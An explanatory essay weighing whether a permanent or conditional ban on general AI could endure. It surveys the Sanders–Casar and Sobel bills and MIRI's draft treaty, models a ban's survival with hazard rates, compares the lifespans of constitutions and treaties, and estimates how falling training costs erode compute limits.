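# Could a permanent ban on general AI last?

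## What an indefinite ban on general AI would forbid and who proposes one

An indefinite ban on general AI would make it illegal, with no end date, to build AI systems that can do most human cognitive work. Several campaign groups and a few legislators want one, usually calling it a ban on superintelligence, and in September 2026 sympathetic lawmakers put bills before the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Neither has become law. The public argument has mostly been about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify a ban, which is a separate question from how long a ban could last. A ban could weaken as training gets cheaper and governments change, and the reward for breaking it may grow with every year that others comply. But some weapons bans have lasted for generations, and may have become harder to break as people got used to them.

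### General AI, superintelligence and permitted tools

General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), means AI that can do most human cognitive work across many fields, usually including long tasks it carries out on its own. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Permitted tools are the narrow or existing AI systems that a ban would leave legal, such as a program that reads medical scans.

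Most of the proposals name superintelligence as their target but also cover less capable systems, because a ban that began only once superintelligence existed would come too late. The American bill comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, explains that its definition includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what most people mean by general AI.

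The British *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the Labour MP Alex Sobel, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human performance. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that referred to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A brilliant scientific model with no ability to resist the police might count as superintelligent in the United States but be permitted under the British bill.

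General AI may also already exist. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman is right, a ban on general AI would have to take products off the market, but a ban on superintelligence alone might not.

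### Fixed-term, conditional and permanent bans

Proposed bans differ in when, if ever, they would end. A fixed-term ban expires on a known date. A conditional ban lasts until something happens, for example until scientists agree that they know how to build general AI safely. A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Conditional and permanent bans are both indefinite, because nobody can say in advance how many years they would have to last.

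The clearest fixed-term plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by about ten years, with a pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause has to survive one or two American presidential elections, while a fifty-year ban would have to survive twelve or thirteen, any of which could bring in a president who thinks the agreement was a bad one.

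Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional one can also end because someone judges that its condition has been met, and a government that wants to end the ban has a motive to reach that judgment. If nobody ever meets the condition, the ban has to last as long as a permanent one would. Calling a ban permanent in a statute doesn't guarantee that it will last, because a later legislature can repeal it.

### Chips, training compute and research

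Inspectors can't look for superintelligence before it exists, so a ban has to restrict what goes into making it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows in detail how this might work. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes controls on chips, training compute and research.

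Chips are the easiest to watch. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. MIRI's draft would require monitoring the factories, tracking sales, and moving all but small clusters of chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. Governments would have to keep doing this work, because factories keep making chips, owners resell and scrap them, and somebody has to check what the installed ones are running. As chips improve, a given amount of computing power also costs less and needs less space and electricity, which makes a secret cluster easier to hide.

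Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It serves as a proxy for danger because more compute has generally produced more capable models, and a regulator can estimate it before training starts. The draft treaty forbids training above one limit and requires approval and supervision above a lower one. Algorithmic progress undermines a fixed limit, because better methods reach the same ability with less compute. By the treaty's tenth year, a developer could stay under the limit and still train a model as dangerous as one the limit blocked in the first year.

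Somebody therefore has to keep lowering the limit. MIRI would give this job to a technical body, which would test new models to see whether the limits still work. The body's director-general could change a limit in an emergency for up to thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require unanimous approval from an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The treaty therefore depends on both governments keeping their original promise and repeatedly agreeing to make it stricter.

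Research is the hardest of the three to control. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread across many locations, but not applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Each signatory would need an agency to enforce this at home. MIRI cites precedents including the American "born secret" doctrine, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone thinks of it. But AI researchers work in companies and universities all over the world, new ones graduate every year, and many publish their methods, which can't be made secret again.

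The inputs can also replace one another. A developer with a better method needs less compute, and one willing to take longer can use fewer chips. If the research controls lapsed, the limits on chips and compute would therefore become weaker even if everyone still obeyed them.

### The proposals and where they stand

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures issued the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The supporters included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as Miotti notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Because the Statement is a very short declaration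 and not a legal text, it did not have to specify who would certify the consensus or how to measure public support.

MIRI's draft followed a month later. Unlike the Statement, it has fifteen articles and provides for inspections, a review conference every three years and a procedure for leaving. It has no stated duration. Its full title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and it aims to allow time for research into safe designs, so it belongs with the conditional bans, though it sets no test for when the ban should end. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft straight away, and it outlines smaller steps to take first, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

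ControlAI also wants a treaty and is seeking one through national parliaments. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to develop it. By Miotti's count, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada were warning about superintelligence and calling for binding limits by June 2026. Part of the argument is that time is short, because the resources needed to develop superintelligence might shrink so much within a few years that monitoring becomes impossible.

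The equipment may soon be too small to find, which is a good reason to sign the treaty quickly but also a problem for a ban with no end date. Signing earlier doesn't by itself stop the equipment from shrinking. The treaty would also have to slow the shrinking, which means policing research and chip design for as long as the ban lasts. ControlAI's British bill tries to do some of this by making it an offence to pursue automated AI research.

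Sanders and Casar's bill is the clearest example of a permanent ban. Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two published it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and direct the United States to seek agreements against it with other countries. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, so the bill contains a conditional ban as well. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

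Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the bill, now numbered S. 5493, little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and the president opposes international control of AI. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Casar already seems to be preparing a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. It would apply "until we have better control on the situation". Casar thinks this conditional ban might attract Republicans, but hasn't withdrawn the permanent one, and pointed to it when asked how the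 narrower bill would work.

In Britain, Sobel introduced the ControlAI bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. The draft sets sentences of up to life imprisonment and has no expiry date. It would also create routine work for the home secretary, who would have to review the register of chip suppliers every year, reassess the safety precautions and rehearse emergency plans every six months, and hold a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year. A government that had lost interest could neglect these duties without repealing any of the law.

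The UK government rejected the bill at once, and still did not consider it the right approach after more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). It was also "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The day before the bill appeared, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain should be a country that develops the most advanced AI, "not one that watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A written answer on 28 September restated the policy that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, which is nearly the opposite of banning its development (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,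 2026).

Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Commons timetable listed the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate for 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber on that subject. On 30 November, Burnham went much less far than backing a ban, warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

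### Why MIRI's own authors expect a ban to end

Some of the people who most want a ban don't think it can be permanent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt to the development of superintelligence. On the book's website, the answer to "Can a monitoring regime last forever?" begins, "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed."

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways a ban could eventually fail. Research probably can't be stopped completely, so with enough time somebody would find much more efficient ways of making AI, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. In a footnote, they add that researchers might find those efficient methods by studying how existing language models work. They expect researchers to understand enough to build much more efficient AI long before they understand enough to make it safe. So even a ban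 that let people study today's models would contribute to the research that could end it.

They also think that a ban shouldn't last forever. They guess that a permanent ban would take draconian control over what people think and do. Even if it didn't, they would consider it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They hope for a delay, perhaps of "multiple decades", in which biotechnology could produce people much more intelligent than today's researchers. Those people might then manage the step to superintelligence at the first attempt.

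All of this is judgement, without numerical estimates. "With enough time" could mean thirty years or three hundred, and the first reason is weaker if a treaty does hold back research into efficiency, as MIRI's draft is meant to. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares don't promise that a ban would last, though they have every motive to.

### Four pressures on a ban

Both of their practical reasons are about violations becoming easier. The falling cost of violation is one of four pressures that could erode a ban, and the one campaigners discuss most. A new method or a more efficient chip lowers that cost for rich and poor states alike, and eventually for private groups.

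The temptation to cheat on a ban depends on the expected reward. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building superintelligence or in anyone else building it, because not even the builder could control it. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. They disagree about whether the winner could control it. A leader who shares Miotti's view has little to gain from cheating, however little it costs, while one who shares Trump's has a great deal to gain. That gain could grow each year if safety research or better tools permitted under the ban make control look more achievable.

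A permanent ban would also have to survive political change. Sanders is 85, and the ban would eventually depend on legislators who are now at school or not yet born. They may never feel the alarm that produced it, particularly if the ban works and nothing terrible happens. But they might also grow up thinking of superintelligence as something decent countries don't build.

What a ban covers can shrink step by step without anyone breaking or repealing it, a process called boundary creep. Both bills are open to it. The British draft leaves much of the detail to regulations that ministers can rewrite. The American bill forbids any system with even one of several warning signs, including the ability to automate AI research, and Reason points out that the bill's sponsors have described today's models as able to do that. Read literally, the bill would outlaw products that people already use. A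 regulator could avoid that by reading the clause more narrowly, but the ban would then start to shrink in its first year.

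## How a small yearly chance of failure adds up

Any of these four pressures could end a ban even if it is weak. A permanent ban has to hold every year, so a yearly risk of failure that seems negligible can make the ban more likely than not to fail within a century.

### A constant yearly risk

The hazard rate is the chance that a ban fails in a given year, if it has survived until then. Suppose the rate is the same every year, and call it p. The ban gets through one year with probability 1 − p, through two years with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n years with probability

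S(n) = (1 − p)^n

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it will probably last fifty years but probably not a hundred. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.1%. A century contains 25 American presidential terms, so the chance of failure during each term could be no more than about 0.4%, counting every cause in every country.

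A ban with the same chance of failing every year has a half-life, the period it has a 50% chance of surviving. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the same model for AI systems working through long tasks, and points out that the half-life is the median remaining life from any starting point. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years, whether the ban is new or already a century old. Ord also shows that the period that something has an 80% chance of surviving is about a third of its half-life, or 22 years for this ban.

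Each separate cause of failure adds to the yearly risk. If each of the four pressures independently brought a 0.5% chance of failure a year, the total would be about 2%, and the ban's chance of lasting fifty years would be 36%, compared with 78% for one pressure alone. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on the survival of civilisations, makes a similar calculation with much vaguer inputs. Someone who knows nothing about N separate threats, and treats every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each, should start with a 1 in 2^N chance of surviving them all, or 1 in 16 for four threats. But listing one threat as two would halve that estimate without changing the actual danger, so counting pressures is a poor way to estimate how long a ban would last.

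### Hazards that rise or fall with age

The hazard probably wouldn't stay constant. It might rise as training gets cheaper and permitted tools improve, or fall as people get used to the ban, as may have happened with the bans on nuclear and biological weapons. If h is the hazard at each moment, the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫h)

where ∫h is the total hazard, meaning the yearly rates added up from the start of the ban to time t, and exp(−x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. Here are two made-up cases, one in which the hazard starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every decade, and one in which it starts at 2% and halves.

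| Years | Rising hazard, per year | Chance of surviving so far | Falling hazard, per year | Chance of surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.5% | 95% | 2% | 82% |
| 11–20 | 1% | 86% | 1% | 74% |
| 21–30 | 2% | 70% | 0.5% | 70% |
| 31–40 | 4% | 47% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 41–50 | 8% | 21% | 0.125% | 68% |

In the rising case, the yearly risks add up to 10 × (0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08) = 1.55, so the chance that the ban lasts fifty years is exp(−1.55), or about 21%. In the falling case, the total is 0.3875 and the chance is about 68%. The ban with rising risk is less than a third as likely to last fifty years, even though it has only a quarter of the other ban's yearly risk in the first decade.

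A ban has a chance of lasting forever only if its total hazard over all future years is finite. If the total grows without limit, the ban's chance of surviving, exp(−∫h), shrinks to zero. This happens with any constant hazard, however small. The halving hazard's total never exceeds 0.4, so a ban with that hazard has a 67% chance of never failing. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of research on the limits of human lifespan, explains that statisticians sometimes call the share of permanent survivors the cure fraction.

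*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies the same mathematics to anything that might survive indefinitely, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. To have a chance of lasting forever, a ban needs a yearly hazard that falls fast enough for the hazards of all future years to have a finite sum. A hazard proportional to 1/n, where n is the year, falls slightly too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no upper limit. A ban with a hazard of this kind, starting at 2% in the first year and falling to 1% in the second and 0.67% in the third, is certain to fail eventually, but it would have a 91% chance of lasting fifty years and an 86% chance of lasting a thousand. A ban could therefore last as long as people need it to without being able to last forever.

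### Survival as evidence

Nobody would know a ban's yearly chance of failure when it began, but they could learn something about it from how long the ban lasted. Suppose a new ban is equally likely to be weak, with a 5% chance of failing each year, or strong, with a 0.2% chance. A weak ban has a 7.7% chance of lasting fifty years and a strong one has a 90.5% chance. If the ban lasts fifty years, the probability that it is strong is 90.5 / (90.5 + 7.7), or about 92%.

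The average hazard, weighted by those probabilities, has meanwhile fallen from 2.6% a year to about 0.6%, although neither kind of ban has changed. Old bans can therefore seem to have become more durable with age when the weak ones have simply failed. For the same reason, using an average hazard in the first formula underestimates the chance that a ban will last. A constant 2.6% a year gives a 27% chance of lasting fifty years, while an even mixture of weak and strong bans gives 49%.

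How much we could learn from a ban's survival depends on the conditions it survived. If training general AI cost billions of dollars for the first forty years, survival over those years would be weak evidence about what happens once it costs a few thousand. An undiscovered violation would also look like survival. And even decades of survival may not help us tell some possibilities apart. Both made-up cases in the table above have a 70% chance of reaching year 30, so getting there wouldn't shift the odds between them, even though one ban then faces a 4% yearly chance of failure and the other 0.25%.

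### Repairable and irreversible violations

All of these formulas treat failure as permanent, but most broken rules are repairable. If somebody breaks a ban once every twenty years on average, and it takes two years to put right, the ban is in force about 91% of the time, after fifty years or after five hundred. The United States has treated its membership of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, rather like this. It left under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*

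Whether a ban on general AI survives a violation depends on what the violator builds. If inspectors find an illegal training run, they can shut it down and take the chips, and the ban recovers as long as nobody has copied the model or published the method. They can't do that to a superintelligence that is already beyond anyone's control. The ban's yearly chance of failure is therefore the rate of violations multiplied by the share that become irreversible before anyone stops them. If there is a 5% chance of a violation each year and one in 25 violations becomes irreversible, the yearly chance of failure is 0.2% and the ban has a 90% chance of lasting fifty years. If one in five becomes irreversible, the yearly chance of failure is 1% and the chance of lasting fifty years falls to 61%. A government could make the ban last longer by deterring violations or by catching them sooner.

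The number of actors able to build general AI matters just as much. If N actors each have an independent chance q of irreversibly breaking the ban in a given year, the yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q stays at 0.1% for each actor, the hazard is 0.2% with two actors, 1% with ten, and 4.9% with fifty. With fifty actors, the ban has only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years.

Governments don't act independently, though. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 occasions between 1945 and 2010 on which a state left a multilateral treaty while others stayed in, but treats only 222 as initial exits, because one departure makes others more likely. These later departures matter a lot if a ban could survive one departure but not ten, though they hardly matter if a single violation can be fatal.

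Eubanks also describes lowering the hazard by making copies. If hard drives each have a 50% chance of failing in a year, someone who starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail has a 29% chance of keeping the data forever. The nearest equivalent for a ban is several controls that a violator must get past. If chip tracking, compute monitoring and research controls each miss a violation one time in ten, independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But Eubanks warns that any constant risk of losing every copy at once, such as from a comet hitting the planet, reduces the chance of surviving forever to zero. A ban's controls share such a risk, because a government that loses interest can stop funding all of them in the same budget.

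### The argument about AI, and replies to it

The essay *Why I think pause is impossible* makes a similar compounding argument about AI. It describes superintelligence as an "absorbing" state, one that the world can't leave once somebody reaches it. A pause can then last forever only if the yearly chances of somebody reaching it add up to a finite total. The essay argues that they don't, because the world keeps gaining computing power and capable actors, and this stops the yearly chance from shrinking toward zero.

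The sum is right, but it doesn't show that a pause is impossible. The essay connects it to the folk theorem, a result in game theory about when players who keep meeting can sustain cooperation, and claims that cooperation requires a positive chance of the game going on forever. But cooperation can survive a constant chance that the game will end after each round, if that chance is small enough and the players care enough about later rounds. In a footnote, the essay accepts this for games that end by accident, but argues that here a player would end the game on purpose, in order to win. So the argument depends on how much a player could win by ending the game and whether anyone could stop them, and the infinite sum adds little to it.

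One reader replied that building superintelligence plausibly becomes less dangerous as people learn how to manage it, and that a ban gives them time to learn. Until then, someone who cheats may lose along with everyone else, so there is less temptation to cheat early. The essay's author answered that the people still willing to cheat would be the most reckless. The reader also conceded that the temptation would return once people were close to being able to build superintelligence safely, which suggests that the yearly chance of failure would stay low for a while and then rise towards the end of the ban.

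Others disagree about what it would take to keep the yearly chance of failure low. Matthew Barnett, quoted in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, thinks an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state, because otherwise it "would fail in the long run". *Muddling along* responds that people should give more weight to a "boring future" in which regulation stifles one field and the rest of society carries on as before. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, are closer to Barnett on whether a ban could be permanent, but they want to know how much time it could provide. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, a ban has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. That might be enough if people could find another way forward in that time, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wants a permanent ban.

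### How long constitutions, treaties and organisations have lasted

There are no old AI bans to measure, so the nearest numbers come from other institutions that people meant to last. National constitutions are the best studied. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced 792 of them from 1789 to 2006. They estimated that half end by 18 years and only 19% last 50. That 19% survival rate implies an average chance of ending of about 3.3% a year. About 7% last less than two years. Coups more than doubled the risk of replacement, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, put the median lifespan at 19 years.

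The researchers also asked whether constitutions become more likely to fail with age, as they get out of step with the world, or less likely, as people grow attached to them and they "crystallize". Their data weakly support the second possibility. In the 2007 paper, the risk peaks at around ages ten and thirty-five and doesn't settle down until almost fifty. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) gives the book's version of the curve, which has a single peak of about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age fifteen and falls to about 20 by age fifty. Those rates are too low to fit a median lifespan of nineteen years, so the fall is more believable than the rates themselves. Some of the fall could also come from weak constitutions dying early, as in the example of weak and strong bans.

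Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years if it was easy to amend, and 13% if it was hard to amend. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported that Ginsburg and Melton credited the same flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, which turned 200 that year. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100, though many of the others were still in force and less than 100 years old. The count of surviving constitutions includes any that lost most of their original content. An AI ban could likewise survive because governments can change it, but end up forbidding very little.

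The answer also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found that constitutions had lasted 43 years on average in Western Europe and North America but only 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The trend over time is also unclear. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions had shorter lives after the First World War than before it, while Jones found that Latin American and Caribbean constitutions written since 1945 had lasted longer than earlier ones. Each of these groups would give a different estimate of how long an American ban would last, and all of them consist of constitutions, which are harder to repeal than an ordinary statute like Sanders and Casar's.

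Countries rarely leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no increase in recent years. In about half of these cases, the country later returned. Their earlier paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cites research showing that more than a third of such organisations have died, but finds that withdrawals in general don't cause these deaths. The risk does rise when a founding member leaves. Surprisingly, organisations are more likely to survive when an economically powerful member leaves, often because the organisation reforms or the country returns. I wouldn't expect that last result to apply to an AI ban. UNESCO can keep running its programmes without the United States, but if the United States left a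 ban on superintelligence, the ban would no longer bind the country perhaps best placed to build it.

Treaties look the most durable. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) found 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member through a formal exit. Of the 265 treaties concluded from 1945 to 1949, 37, or 14%, had lost one. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but a constant yearly chance of exit would also produce this pattern, because the oldest treaties have had the most time to lose a member. Those 265 treaties had existed for about 57 years, so 14% works out to about a 0.26% chance of a first exit per year.

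That rate overstates the risk to a ban in one way, because a multilateral treaty stays in force for everyone else when a member leaves, and some exits only clear out agreements that no longer do anything. It understates the risk in other ways. Helfer's count of exits leaves out treaties without an exit clause, and it can't include states that stayed in a treaty and secretly broke it, which is the failure that AI campaigners have most reason to fear. Members of many treaties also have little reason to stop complying, whereas an AI ban would forbid something that some leaders believe would let them dominate the world. Even so, the comparison is a useful check on claims that a ban would be permanent. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, an AI ban would have to fail less than half as often as those postwar treaties lost their first member.

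## Falling training costs and the compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty

An AI ban would forbid something that gets several times cheaper every year, which few of those postwar treaties did. MIRI's draft treaty is the best place to see how falling costs would affect a ban, because it sets specific limits and a procedure for changing them.

### What the draft would limit

MIRI's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets three limits on training, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that existed when the treaty began. Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list,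 and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The treaty's top limit of 10^24 FLOP would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, partly to leave room for better algorithms, and they describe the figures as guesses. Better algorithms may already have used up some of that room. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in the trend they cite, a 10^24 FLOP run in November 2026 can do what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when they published the draft.

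The draft's chip rules apply to any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register them, and would then update the register every 90 days. A private cluster of 16 H100s running efficiently could reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which training is unsupervised, in about a week. It would take two years to reach the top limit of 10^24 FLOP.

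Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The biggest sites are conspicuous because they use so much electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares the power use of each chip to that of an average American home, and of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city.

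The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, but any lasting change would need approval from both the United States and China. The version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would instead let a majority of a fifteen-member council decide. That would make the limits easier to lower, but the United States and China might be less willing to sign a treaty that let other countries outvote them.

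### How quickly a safety margin closes

If the compute needed to build a given model starts at M times the treaty's limit and falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches the limit in ln(M) / ln(r) years. Suppose that when the treaty takes effect, building a dangerous model takes at least 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the top limit. If that requirement falls by 3× a year, a developer could train the model within the limit after 4.2 years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 3× to 60× a year. At 60×, it would take 1.1 years.

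Hardware improves more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.3× a year, so a hundredfold gain takes about 18 years. Better chips don't reduce the number of operations a model needs, so they weaken the controls on chips but don't weaken a limit set in FLOP. Together, the two rates cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of 3.9 a year, or a hundredfold in 3.4 years.

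The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but not for long. After 8.4 years of progress at 3× a year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^22, and its developer could train it in a week on a small cluster without needing approval. To keep pace with this progress for ten years, the technical body would have to cut the top limit by a factor of 59,000, to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could perform that much computation in 18 minutes. A ban meant to last for decades therefore has to slow the progress itself.

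Nobody knows the rate precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between 3× and 4× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviews a wider set, with error bars from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, though Ho says this might change from day to day. A hundredfold margin would last two years at 10× a year and more than six and a half years at 2×.

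Ho also thinks that much of this progress comes from better data, including text produced by stronger models. An early example was DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the compute. The usual way of counting training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Models from before a ban could therefore help developers build capable new ones below the limit, though copying alone doesn't produce models more capable than the old ones. A ban that started later would leave better models to copy.

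### Matthew Barnett's argument about chip prices

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that making chips more expensive wouldn't hold back AI for long. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, a decade of ordinary progress might undo the increase. At the newer figure of 1.3× a year, that would take 8.8 years.

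Barnett also suggested, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much compute cost roughly $1 million in 2023. If the price fell by a factor of 1.3 each year, it would be about $455,000 by 2026, close to Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for a cluster that could do the training in two years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, matching a model that cost $1 million in 2023 would cost about $17,000 in 2026.

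The brain comparison is speculative. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and few people would have called any of them human-level. Barnett's price argument also assumes that chips would keep improving under a ban. MIRI's draft would forbid work on better AI chips and on better ways of making them. Governments might manage to enforce this because very few companies can make advanced chips. Algorithms are harder to control because improving them doesn't require a factory.

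### Whether a ban would slow algorithmic progress

All these rates come from years when AI companies were buying more and more chips. If finding better algorithms depends on having more compute, a ban that capped compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective.

The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute these models needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10×. They estimated that other known improvements multiplied this by less than another 10×, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

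Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of models in 2017. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value grew with compute: the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data.

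This would mean that much of developers' apparent algorithmic progress came from using a couple of good ideas in ever larger models, and a compute limit would prevent that scaling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same results to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with the actual growth, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Fixing compute would lengthen the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, so a hundredfold margin would last about seven years instead of four. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so the margin would last much longer if nobody made another discovery that large.

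The evidence is fairly thin, though. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about models of 10^23 FLOP depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also leave out improvements to data and to the later stages of training. 10^18 FLOP is only one-millionth of the treaty's top limit, and progress could be faster in models close to that limit than in the tiny ones Gundlach and colleagues studied.

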